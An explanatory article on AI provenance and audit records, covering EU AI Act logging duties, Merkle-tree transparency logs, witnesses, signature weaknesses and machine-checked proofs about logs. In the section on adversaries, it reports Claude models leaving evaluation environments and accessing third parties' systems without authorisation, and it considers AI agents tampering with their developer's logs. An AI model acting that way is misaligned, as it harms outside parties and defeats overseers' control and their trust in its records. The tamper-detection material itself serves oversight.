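# Formal verification and its limits for AI provenance and audit records

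## What AI provenance records are and what a proof about their software means

A provenance record is a stored statement of what went into an AI model or what someone did with it, such as the source of a dataset or the date a company put a model into service. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide for AI systems, follows IBM in defining provenance as a history of where data came from, assembled from metadata as the data moves through successive processes. Developers need such histories because they can't reconstruct a model's past from the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, often billions of them. No known method can recover a full list of the training data from the weights, let alone the name of the person who approved the release, so anyone who needs this information later depends on what people and programs recorded at the time.

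Programs write most of these records, and programs have bugs. One remedy is formal verification, which means producing a machine-checked proof that a program, or a mathematical model of it, has a stated property for every input the proof covers. How much the proof helps someone reading the records depends on what they want to know and on what else has to work besides the program.

### What the records contain

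Before training starts, a developer can record the base model (if there is one), the datasets, the code, and the configuration, meaning settings such as how many times the program passes over the data. The developer can then add the run's start and end times, the amount of computing it used, and snapshots of the weights saved during training. Engineers call these snapshots checkpoints, a word with a different meaning in transparency logs. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the European Union's AI Act, recommends giving each dataset and each run a unique identifier, so that someone can later reconstruct how a model was made.

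Deployment produces far more records, and more varied ones, including the model version, users' requests, outputs, errors and human approvals. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs concentrate on events inside the system, such as inputs, timestamps and tool calls. The paper argues that this is too little when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or supervise. For example, a log can contain a name and the word "approved" without showing whether that person read anything first.

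Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset) to rank job applications. The developer's software writes eight entries, and an auditor reads them a year later.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Base model | Name, version and fingerprint of the original weights |
| 2. Dataset | Fingerprint of the file of past applications |
| 3. Training code | Exact version of the source code |
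| 4. Configuration | Fingerprint of the settings file |
| 5. Run start | Time, run identifier, machines |
| 6. Run end | Time, run identifier, computing used |
| 7. Resulting weights | Fingerprint of the new weights |
| 8. Deployment approval | Fingerprint from entry 7, approver, date |

Entry 8 repeats the fingerprint from entry 7, which ties the approval to one particular set of weights. The link between entries 2 and 7 is much weaker, because recording both fingerprints does not establish that the weights were trained on that dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reviews cryptographic tools for each stage, from data sourcing to the deletion of learned data. It identifies the same difficulty, concluding that the field needs tools that link efficiently from one stage to the next as well as efficient tools for single stages.

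### Why outsiders want to read them in late 2026

European law now requires record-keeping, though the duty has been postponed for many systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the AI Act's central rule: high-risk AI systems must technically allow the automatic recording, over their lifetime, of events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 12 itself does not require anyone to protect the logs against alteration. Under Article 19, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, so an auditor who comes after a year may find that some have been lawfully deleted. The required technical documentation covers more of the training side. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists third-party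 models, the provenance of datasets, computing resources, and test logs dated and signed by the people responsible.

These duties were to apply to AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Its recitals attribute the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Act's chapter on providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Annex XI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for these providers to document the training process, the type and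 provenance of the data, the number of data points and the computing used.

In the United States the pressure is political. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors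 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments it lists concerns records, but an auditor judging in 2027 whether controls worked in 2026 will need records from that year.

### Who might want a record to be false

Suppose an outside intruder adds poisoned examples to the file of job applications before training. Anyone who holds the clean original could detect the change from an accurate entry 2, so the intruder wants to replace that entry with one that matches the original. Intruders usually control some machines for a limited time, but they rarely control all the developer's keys or the copies that other people hold.

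An insider starts with more access. An engineer who released the model without asking anyone may want to write entry 8 afterwards and backdate it, and may hold a genuine key for doing so. AI agents that work inside a company belong in this group too, because a model with write access to its developer's log would have an insider's powers. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed third parties' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from evaluation environments, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own.

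The developer is the hardest adversary to guard against, since it chooses the software, owns the machines, holds the keys and employs the witnesses. It may also have a motive to falsify its records. Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt from most of the duties unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The exemption depends on the day the first unit of that type and model reached the market or went into service. A developer whose hiring model went live on 10 December 2027 could therefore avoid a good deal of work by backdating entry 8 to 20 November. The same regulation provides for fines on companies that give the EU's AI Office "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request, but a company can be fined only if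 someone discovers the falsehood.

### Four questions for the auditor

With the eight entries in front of her, the auditor has four separate things to find out:

- Has anyone altered the entry?
- Is any entry missing?
- Was the entry true when written?
- Did the software that handled the entry behave as specified?

Alteration is the easiest to deal with, and the main tool is the hash, the fingerprint in the table above. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing a single letter in the file gives an unrelated value. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than values, but nobody can feasibly find two. The best general method needs about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which would take some ten trillion years on a machine that made a billion billion attempts a second. The auditor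 therefore recomputes the hash of the dataset and compares it with entry 2. If the developer has deleted the dataset, she can't make this comparison, and she can't inspect the data from the hash alone.

Someone who replaces a file can also replace its hash. Digital signatures make that harder. The signer uses a private key to sign a particular record and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A provenance record signed this way is a signed statement. (Many software tools call it an attestation, a word that hardware engineers use for a chip's statement about the software loaded on it.) An intruder without the private key cannot forge a signed statement. The developer, however, can change entry 2 and sign it again, and the new signature will be as valid as the old. To catch this, the auditor needs some trace of the original that left the developer's hands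 at the time. A transparency log is meant to provide that trace. It is an append-only list that ties its entries together in a tree of hashes, and outsiders can catch its operator if it rewrites them.

An entry can be missing because the developer removed it or because the developer never submitted it. If the developer wrote entry 6 and later removed it, an auditor can detect the gap with a good log. But suppose the developer ran the fine-tuning three times, disliked the first two models' results for older applicants, and recorded only the third run. The eight entries would look complete, because no log can reveal an entry that nobody submitted. The auditor would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a bill for three times as much computing as entry 6 reports.

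Hashes and signatures also don't establish that an entry was true. Entry 2 comes from a script that opens a file and computes its hash. If the training program then opens a different file, the entry is false, but every later check still succeeds. The capture point is where an event becomes a record, and any error there enters the log. RAND cites the company Cleanlab as observing that data tracking typically starts when the data enters a system, so earlier tampering goes unrecorded too.

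### What a proof about the software means

The fourth question allows for accidental faults. A logging program might lose one of two entries that arrive in the same millisecond, or overwrite the oldest entry when the disk fills up. Testers look for such faults by trying cases, but they can try only a tiny share of the possible cases because a single 1,000-byte entry can have 2<sup>8000</sup> different values.

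A proof begins with a specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. For the operation that adds an entry *e* to a log of *n* entries, it could read:

append(⟨*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>n</sub>⟩, *e*) = ⟨*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>n</sub>, *e*⟩

After an append, the old entries stay as they were, in the same order, and the new one comes last. The auditor wants a broader guarantee that the log always begins with everything it contained at any earlier moment. The usual proof first establishes that this property holds when the log is empty, which is trivial, and then that every operation the program offers preserves it, whatever the log and the input. The property therefore holds after any sequence of operations, including those no tester thought of. If the program also has a delete operation, the second step fails for that operation and the property can't be proved. A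 specification that covered only "append" would not have exposed this problem.

It is easy to make mistakes in long arguments of this kind, so people write them in a formal language and run them through a proof checker. The checker is a small program that compares every step with a fixed list of logical rules and rejects the whole proof if one step does not follow. Readers then do not have to trust the proof's author, who may be an engineer or another program, but they do have to trust the checker and read the specification. The property above concerns only the order and survival of entries, so it would also hold for a log of eight false entries, or for a log to which the developer never sent anything.

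### The trusted computing base

The parts of a system on which a security guarantee depends are called its trusted computing base. The term dates from the 1970s, when military users with different clearances shared one computer, and its operating system was too large for anyone to check. James P. Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that decides whether to allow each attempt to reach data. Nobody must be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. By 1979 G. H. Nibaldi of MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, had written a specification for what she called a trusted computing base. The Defense Department made the term official in its 1983 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which defined it as all the hardware,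 firmware and software responsible for enforcing the security policy. The book's highest class, A1, called for formal verification of a system's design but accepted an informal demonstration that the working code matched that design.

A component belongs to the trusted computing base if its failure can break the guarantee. The word "trusted" is misleading, since even a badly made component can belong to the base. For the append-only property, the base includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine code, the operating system, the disk and the processor. If the guarantee also relies on hashes and signatures, the base includes the people who hold the signing keys and the assumption that nobody can find two different files with the same hash.

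What the auditor can leave in the trusted base depends on whom she suspects. If she suspects an outside intruder, she may reasonably trust the developer's system administrators to install the verified program and leave it unchanged. If she suspects the developer, she needs evidence from another source that the administrators ran the verified program, because they work for the developer.

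## How a log makes tampering detectable

The developer could give the auditor a trace of the original entry 2 by sending her a copy of every entry on the day it is logged, but a busy AI service can produce a billion entries, many of them confidential. Cryptographers have found structures that give her nearly the same protection from a single 32-byte hash.

### Hash chains

The simplest of these structures is the hash chain. The logging software starts from a fixed value *c*<sub>0</sub> and hashes each new entry *e*<sub>i</sub> together with the previous result:

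*c*<sub>i</sub> = HASH(*c*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>)

The sign ‖ means that one string of bytes directly follows another. The value *c*<sub>8</sub> depends on all eight entries and their order. Suppose the auditor receives *c*<sub>8</sub> on the day of the approval and the developer later changes entry 2. Then *c*<sub>2</sub> and every value after it change, so the new *c*<sub>8</sub> no longer matches the auditor's copy.

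Checking an early entry in a long chain takes a lot of work. To test entry 2 against *c*<sub>8</sub>, the auditor needs *c*<sub>1</sub> and every entry from 2 to 8, because each step uses the result of the one before. To check an early entry in a log of a billion, she would have to hash nearly all of them, including other people's requests to the model. The developer could keep the contents private by chaining the entries' hashes instead, but the auditor would still have to download 32 gigabytes of hashes to check one early entry.

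### The Merkle tree

A Merkle tree reduces the work of checking a log by combining hashes in pairs. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) define such a tree for public logs of website certificates, the documents that tie a website to its public key. They note that the mechanism would work for any binary data. It also works at scale, since Certificate Transparency had logged more than 12 billion certificates by March 2021, according to Hu, Hooshmand and colleagues in *Merkle2*.

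The tree needs two formulas, one for entries (the leaves) and one for the nodes above them:

leaf = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. If A to H are the leaf hashes of entries 1 to 8, then AB is the node above A and B, and the whole tree looks like this:

```
                    root
                 /        \
            ABCD            EFGH
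           /    \          /    \
         AB      CD      EF      GH
        /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
       A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
entry  1    2  3    4  5    6  7    8
```

The prefixes distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, AB would equal HASH(A ‖ B), and a 64-byte entry A ‖ B would have the same hash. A log of four such entries (A ‖ B, C ‖ D, E ‖ F and G ‖ H) would then have the same root as the real log of eight entries, and the operator could present either list. With the prefixes, an entry and a node can share a hash only if someone finds a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash.

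When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below that number and the right branch holds the rest. A six-entry log therefore has four entries on the left and two on the right. This rule gives every log size exactly one shape.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose the auditor holds the root and a copy of entry 2. To show that the entry is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof, which contains the other hashes the auditor needs to compute the root from her copy. For entry 2, these are A, CD and EFGH.

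| Step | What the auditor computes | Hash taken from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry 2) | none |
| 2 | AB = HASH(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B) | A |
| 3 | ABCD = HASH(0x01 ‖ AB ‖ CD) | CD |
| 4 | root = HASH(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ EFGH) | EFGH |

She then compares the result of step 4 with the root she already holds. The entry's position determines which hash goes on the left. Entry 2 is at position 1 when counting from zero, which is 001 in binary. The digits apply to the proof's hashes from right to left, so the 1 puts the first hash on the left and the two zeros put the others on the right.

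To substitute a false entry 2, the developer would have to find three other hashes that lead to the same root, and this requires a collision. The auditor's calculation and the one that originally produced the root end in the same value. If their inputs to the last step differ, the developer has found a collision. If those inputs agree, both calculations contain the same ABCD, and the same reasoning applies one level down. At the bottom the inputs are two different entries, so there must be a collision at some level. Researchers have since used computers to check arguments of this kind.

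Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a billion entries, the proof has about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, whereas the hash chain needed gigabytes. The hashes hide the other entries as long as those entries are hard to guess. Someone who knows that entry 1 names one of ten public models can hash all ten possible entries and see which one gives A. Including a random number in each entry prevents this.

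### Proving that nothing earlier changed

An inclusion proof covers one entry in one version of the log, so to check that the log is append-only, the auditor must compare two versions. Suppose she saved the root after entry 6, when the training run had ended, and the log now has eight entries. The operator sends her a consistency proof, again made up of three hashes: EF, GH and ABCD.

She first rebuilds the old root from two of them, as HASH(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ EF), and compares it with the one she saved. Then she computes EFGH = HASH(0x01 ‖ EF ‖ GH) and, from that, the new root HASH(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ EFGH), which she compares with the root the operator now publishes. If both comparisons succeed, both trees contain the same ABCD and EF, and those two hashes fix the content and order of entries 1 to 6. GH covers only the new entries.

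If the developer had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different ABCD. The old value would fail the second comparison, and the new value would fail the first. The auditor does not read any entries during this check. The proof for a log of *n* entries contains at most ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, or 31 for a billion entries.

### Checkpoints and monitors

Both proofs end in a comparison with a root hash, so the auditor has to know that the root hash came from the operator. The operator therefore signs a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment. Laurie and colleagues call it a signed tree head and include a timestamp. Anyone who keeps a checkpoint can use it to detect later changes to any entry up to that size.

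Checkpoints also limit backdating. Take the developer who backdates entry 8 from 10 December 2027 to 20 November. If an outsider holds a checkpoint from 5 December with a size of seven, entry 8 must have joined the log after 5 December. (A developer who planned ahead could still log a false approval in November.)

A new entry has no protection until someone outside receives a checkpoint that covers it. RFC 9162 narrows this gap by requiring the log to return a signed promise, when it accepts an entry, to include it within a fixed time. If the entry never appears, the submitter can show the promise as evidence. This helps an outside evaluator who submits test results to the developer's log, but not when the developer submits entries to its own log. Frequent checkpoints help in both cases, and Hu and colleagues' system can publish one every second.

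People also use "verifying a log" loosely. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four meanings: checking that an entry is included, that a new checkpoint is consistent with earlier ones, that all users see the same entries, and that the entries themselves contain no sign of wrongdoing. Monitors do the last check. They are people or organisations who download every entry and know what a proper one looks like. For instance, someone who never approved a release is well placed to notice an approval under their name.

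A monitor has to read everything because a time-ordered tree offers no short proof that a search was complete. If the auditor asks for all recorded training runs of the hiring model and receives one, an inclusion proof confirms that the run is in the log, but the log may also contain two others. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2019) explain in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* that trees ordered by time have short append-only proofs and long lookup proofs, while trees sorted by name have the reverse. Their design makes both kinds of proof short, and its proof for a name with 32 values among a million entries takes 94 kibibytes. However, the design needs hundreds of gibibytes of memory for a log of about that size, and they say it is not yet practical. Hu and colleagues get short proofs of both kinds with ordinary hashes by placing trees sorted by name inside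 a tree ordered by time.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator can pass every check described so far and still deceive people by keeping two logs. Entry 2 gives the fingerprint of a balanced dataset in the log the auditor sees, and the fingerprint of the dataset the developer really used in the log a customer sees. Each log has its own root, valid checkpoints and valid proofs. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that it defeats the auditing methods in RFC 9162, and that anyone relying on the specification alone must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

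The deception is hard to keep up, though. Once the operator has given the auditor and the customer different roots for the same log size, no later root can be consistent with both unless someone has found a hash collision. The operator must therefore maintain both versions for as long as either of them keeps asking, a property that Tomescu and colleagues discuss as fork consistency. If the auditor and the customer ever compare checkpoints, they will have the operator's signatures on two different roots for the same size. They can show these to anyone, and the operator can't explain them as a network fault.

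An auditor and a customer may never meet to compare checkpoints, so witnesses do this for them. A witness is an independent party that stores the last checkpoint it accepted from a log. When a new checkpoint arrives, the witness's software requests a consistency proof, checks it, stores the new checkpoint and only then countersigns it. The witness does not read the entries, so the work takes little computation and the entries can stay confidential.

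The number of witnesses an operator must corrupt to present a split view depends on how many countersignatures readers require. Suppose there are five witnesses and every reader requires four countersignatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need eight countersignatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never does that, so the operator would have to corrupt three. If readers required only three countersignatures, one corrupt witness could be enough. In general, with *n* witnesses and a threshold of *k*, a split view requires at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses. A high threshold makes the log more vulnerable to outages. With four out of five, it can't publish an acceptable checkpoint while two witnesses are offline. The calculation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses and that the developer doesn't control those witnesses.

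### Trust for honesty and trust for service

Transparency.dev concludes that with all the checks on the operator in place, "nobody needs to trust the log operator", because people will catch an operator that misbehaves. Hu and colleagues state a similar result precisely for their own system and sketch the proof. They assume a collision-resistant hash function and unforgeable signatures. They also assume that users can reach the server and at least one honest outside checker, that the honest checkers can reach the server and one another, that the server sends each of them a root hash in every period, and that everyone follows the protocol, including the person who owns the records. Under those conditions, if a user looks up a record and gets a wrong answer, at least one honest party detects a violation by the server.

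Several of those conditions concern communication, for which the auditor still depends on the operator. The operator can switch off the server, lose its disks, refuse new entries or ignore a request for a proof. The auditor will notice, but she can't tell from the silence whether the cause is fraud or a broken cable. She also can't rebuild a lost entry from a 32-byte root, so she may learn from a failed comparison that someone changed entry 2 but not what it used to contain. The natural remedy is for monitors to keep full copies. Operators of working logs have had enough trouble with corrupted data and compromised keys to make such copies worth paying for.

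### What the cryptography has to provide

The argument about inclusion proofs assumed collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A weaker property, second-preimage resistance, means that nobody who is given one input can feasibly find another with the same hash. The weaker property would be enough against an intruder who arrives after the developer has logged an honest entry 2, but not against the developer, who could prepare two datasets with the same hash in advance, log that hash, train on one dataset and show the auditor the other. For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding a collision takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, against 2<sup>256</sup> for a second preimage, so the developer's task is much easier. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function,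 by an attack that required control over both files.

Signatures need to be existentially unforgeable, meaning that an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on any messages they choose still can't produce one on any new message. If this fails for the operator's signature scheme, outsiders can fabricate checkpoints, and a dishonest operator can dismiss real evidence of a split view as a forgery. If it fails for the witnesses' scheme, the operator can forge their countersignatures. In either case, an auditor who saved a root before the failure can still catch any change to the entries beneath it, because the hashes still work.

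The private keys also have to stay private, which mathematics cannot guarantee. This assumption matters less for the operator's own key, because the operator might be the one tampering with the log and already has that key. The witnesses' keys and old checkpoints held by other people protect against tampering by the operator.

### Forward-secure logs

A different design, forward-secure logging, deals with stolen keys on a machine that may have no outside contact. The machine and the verifier start with a shared secret key *k*<sub>1</sub>. The machine uses it to compute entry 1's authentication tag, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then derives *k*<sub>2</sub> = HASH(*k*<sub>1</sub>) and erases *k*<sub>1</sub>. Every later entry gets its own key in the same way. An intruder who breaks in after entry 6 finds only *k*<sub>7</sub>. He can forge entries from entry 7 onwards,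 but he can't run the hash function backwards to obtain *k*<sub>2</sub>, so he can't write a new entry 2 with a valid tag.

He can still delete the end of the log. If he removes everything after entry 4 and stops the machine, the verifier can't tell this from a power cut unless she knows how many entries to expect. The design also gives little protection against the developer, who can keep a copy of *k*<sub>1</sub> and rewrite the whole log. Variants with public-key signatures let outsiders verify the log without being able to forge it, but a developer can keep the first private key just as easily.

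Someone who steals the signing key of a witnessed transparency log is in a similar position to the intruder with *k*<sub>7</sub>. They can add false entries, but honest witnesses will refuse a checkpoint that rewrites old ones because the consistency proof fails. This protection depends on the witnesses' stored checkpoints, while the forward-secure log relies on erased keys. The two designs combine well because a forward-secure log can protect entries until the next checkpoint is published.

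### Records that outlast their algorithms

An entry from 2026 may matter in a lawsuit in 2045, and signature schemes weaken with time. RSA, one of the oldest still in use, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number, 16 days after the previous record (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The same month, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a forgery technique that is practical against the once-common 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses.

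*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to the same report. A Russian report, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), gives a 3.5-fold reduction in computation and, in its title, a figure of four billion requests for one forgery. If the machine that holds the key must answer each of those requests, a log that signs one checkpoint a second would need about 127 years to supply them, while a service that signs a billion records a day would need four days.

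Few people would choose 1024-bit RSA for a new log, but the signature schemes they do choose came into question in early December 2026. RFC 9162 allows signatures on two 256-bit elliptic curves, P-256 and the one used by Ed25519. On 2 December the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA's accompanying advice flags every curve except two larger ones. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger of the common curves and longer RSA keys.

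Hurst's point weakens the inference without refuting it. Soghoian (2026) reports a further hint in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. Either way, the practical advice for someone who runs a log is to move to post-quantum signatures sooner.

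Post-quantum signatures are designed to withstand a quantum computer, which, if large enough, would break both RSA and elliptic curves. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out the timetable of the US standards agency NIST. It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallows them after 2035, with a federal milestone of 2031 for signatures (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move, and Soghoian reports that it will soon issue a faster timetable.

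Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, for signatures, with 3072-bit RSA or the larger P-384 curve as stopgaps. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. This adds little overhead to a log, because the operator signs checkpoints and one checkpoint can cover thousands of entries. Changing the readers' software is harder. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key is accepted, so an auditor whose program still accepts the log's old key can be deceived by a forgery.

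New algorithms can fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was then a third-round candidate in a NIST competition. A researcher had developed the attack, which halves the effective key size, with the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), it cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it. NIST says it remains confident in the standards it has already adopted, including ML-DSA.

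Renewing a log's signatures takes fairly little work if people do it in time. The latest root covers every earlier entry, so one new signature on it, with new countersignatures from the witnesses, protects the whole history. Renewal also helps protect old signatures inside the entries. Suppose the approver signed entry 8 with P-256 in 2026, and witnesses countersigned a checkpoint covering it with ML-DSA in 2027. If forging P-256 signatures becomes easy in 2035, a reader can still establish that this signature existed in 2027, when forgery was presumably much harder. A new countersignature made after 2035 would not help, because by then the signature could be a forgery.

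RFC 9162 does not let a running log switch algorithms. The operator has to close the old log, publish its final checkpoint and open a new log, which can take that checkpoint as its first entry. To replace a weakened hash function, the operator must also hash every entry again with the new function before anyone can find collisions in the old one, and that requires the entries themselves. If an entry contains only a dataset's fingerprint, as entry 2 does, someone must also have kept the dataset.

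## What has been proved about logs

For a log of eight entries, a reader can follow the argument that passing off a false entry 2 would require a hash collision. But the auditor's program has to be right for every log size, every position and every string of bytes that an operator might send instead of a genuine proof. Researchers have therefore turned the argument into theorems, and some have checked their proofs with a proof checker.

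### The inclusion theorem

Let *E* be a list of *n* entries, root(*E*) the root of its Merkle tree, and *E*[*i*] the entry at position *i*, counting from zero. The auditor's program, check(*e*, *i*, *n*, *R*, *π*), takes an entry, its claimed position, the log size, a root and an inclusion proof, and then accepts or rejects. The theorem she would want is this:

If *R* = root(*E*) and check(*e*, *i*, *n*, *R*, *π*) accepts, then either *e* = *E*[*i*] or collide(*E*, *e*, *i*, *π*) outputs two different inputs with the same hash.

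The theorem is useful only because collide is a specific program. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, so "either *e* = *E*[*i*] or a collision exists" is true even of a checker that accepts everything. Anyone who fooled the auditor could run collide to find a collision, and finding one is infeasible.

The proof is by induction on the size of the log. With one entry, the inclusion proof is empty and the program accepts only if HASH(0x00 ‖ *e*) = HASH(0x00 ‖ *E*[0]). If it accepts and *e* differs from *E*[0], the two hash inputs are the collision.

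For a larger log, assume the theorem holds for every smaller one. Let *k* be the largest power of two below *n*, so the left half of the tree holds *k* entries. If *i* < *k*, the program computes a value *X* for the left half, uses the last hash in the inclusion proof, *Y*, for the right half, and accepts only if HASH(0x01 ‖ *X* ‖ *Y*) equals the root. The real root is HASH(0x01 ‖ root(left) ‖ root(right)). If the two inputs differ, they are a collision. If they agree, *X* = root(left), because every hash is 32 bytes long and so the boundary falls in the same place in both inputs. The program has then accepted *e* at position *i* of a smaller log, where the theorem holds by assumption. If *i* ≥ *k*, the halves swap roles and the position becomes *i* − *k*.

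Now suppose the operator of the eight-entry log tries to pass off a false entry 2. A star marks each value in the auditor's calculation:

| Entries below this node | Input in the auditor's calculation | Input in the real tree | If the inputs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0x01 ‖ ABCD* ‖ EFGH* | 0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ EFGH | ABCD* = ABCD |
| 4 | 0x01 ‖ AB* ‖ CD* | 0x01 ‖ AB ‖ CD | AB* = AB |
| 2 | 0x01 ‖ A* ‖ B* | 0x01 ‖ A ‖ B | B* = B |
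| 1 | 0x00 ‖ false entry | 0x00 ‖ entry 2 | cannot happen |

The collide program works down the table and stops at the first row where the inputs differ. Those inputs have equal hashes, which follows from the row above or, in the top row, from the auditor's program having accepted. The inputs in the last row always differ, so the program always finds a collision.

An auditor who never downloads the entries cannot assume that there is a list behind the root, because a dishonest operator may have made the root up. She needs a second theorem: if her program accepts *e* and *e*′ for the same position, size and root, then *e* = *e*′ or the two inclusion proofs yield a collision. The same induction proves this, with the calculation from the second inclusion proof in place of the real tree. In *Formal Verification of Transparency Systems*, a set of slides for the internet standards body IETF, Linker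 proposes a theorem of this kind for logs of people's public keys. Any proof from the server that a user's program accepts should lead it to the same key.

### Proofs on paper and by machine

*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) defines four ways to cheat and proves by hand that each would require breaking the cryptography.

| Who cheats | What the cheat has to produce |
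|---|---|
| Operator | Two different lists of entries for one checkpoint |
| Operator | A list for a checkpoint, and an accepted inclusion proof for an entry that is not in the list |
| Operator | An accepted consistency proof between two checkpoints, although the first list is not the beginning of the second |
| Monitor | Evidence that an honest operator left out an entry it had promised to include |

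The three results about operators need only a collision-resistant hash function. The result about monitors also needs unforgeable signatures, since a monitor could otherwise fabricate the promise.

The result about inclusion proofs is weaker than the theorem above because it establishes only that the entry is somewhere in the list. An operator could falsely show the deployment approval as the fourth entry, ahead of the start of the training run, without violating that result. The induction used to prove the theorem rules this out too, because it follows the position down to a single leaf.

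Dowling and colleagues also show that extracting a collision takes at most the forger's running time plus a number of hash computations that grows with the square of the list's length. For a billion entries, that is on the order of 10<sup>18</sup> computations, negligible next to the 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) that a direct search needs. They leave out parties who fail to act and do not estimate how long people would take to discover a split view by comparing checkpoints.

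*Formal Verification of Authenticated, Append-Only Skip Lists in Agda* (Miraldo, Carr and colleagues, 2021) re-proves the main properties of a log design by Maniatis and Baker in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. The design already had paper proofs, but those depend on careful readers. The log is a hash chain with shortcuts. For example, the hash for entry 8 covers the hashes for entries 7, 6 and 4 and the start of the log, so a verifier can skip most of the chain when working backward.

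The work in Agda also simplified the design. Miraldo and colleagues found that the Agda proofs needed only one property of the formula for an entry's hash. Unless there is a collision, equal results mean equal data and equal earlier hashes. A simpler formula has the same property, and for entry 8 it combines the data's hash with the earlier hashes in one hash computation instead of five. The design still needs larger proofs than a Merkle tree to show that a log has only grown. In logs of under 1,000 entries, the largest contains 85 hashes, compared with at most 11 for a Merkle tree.

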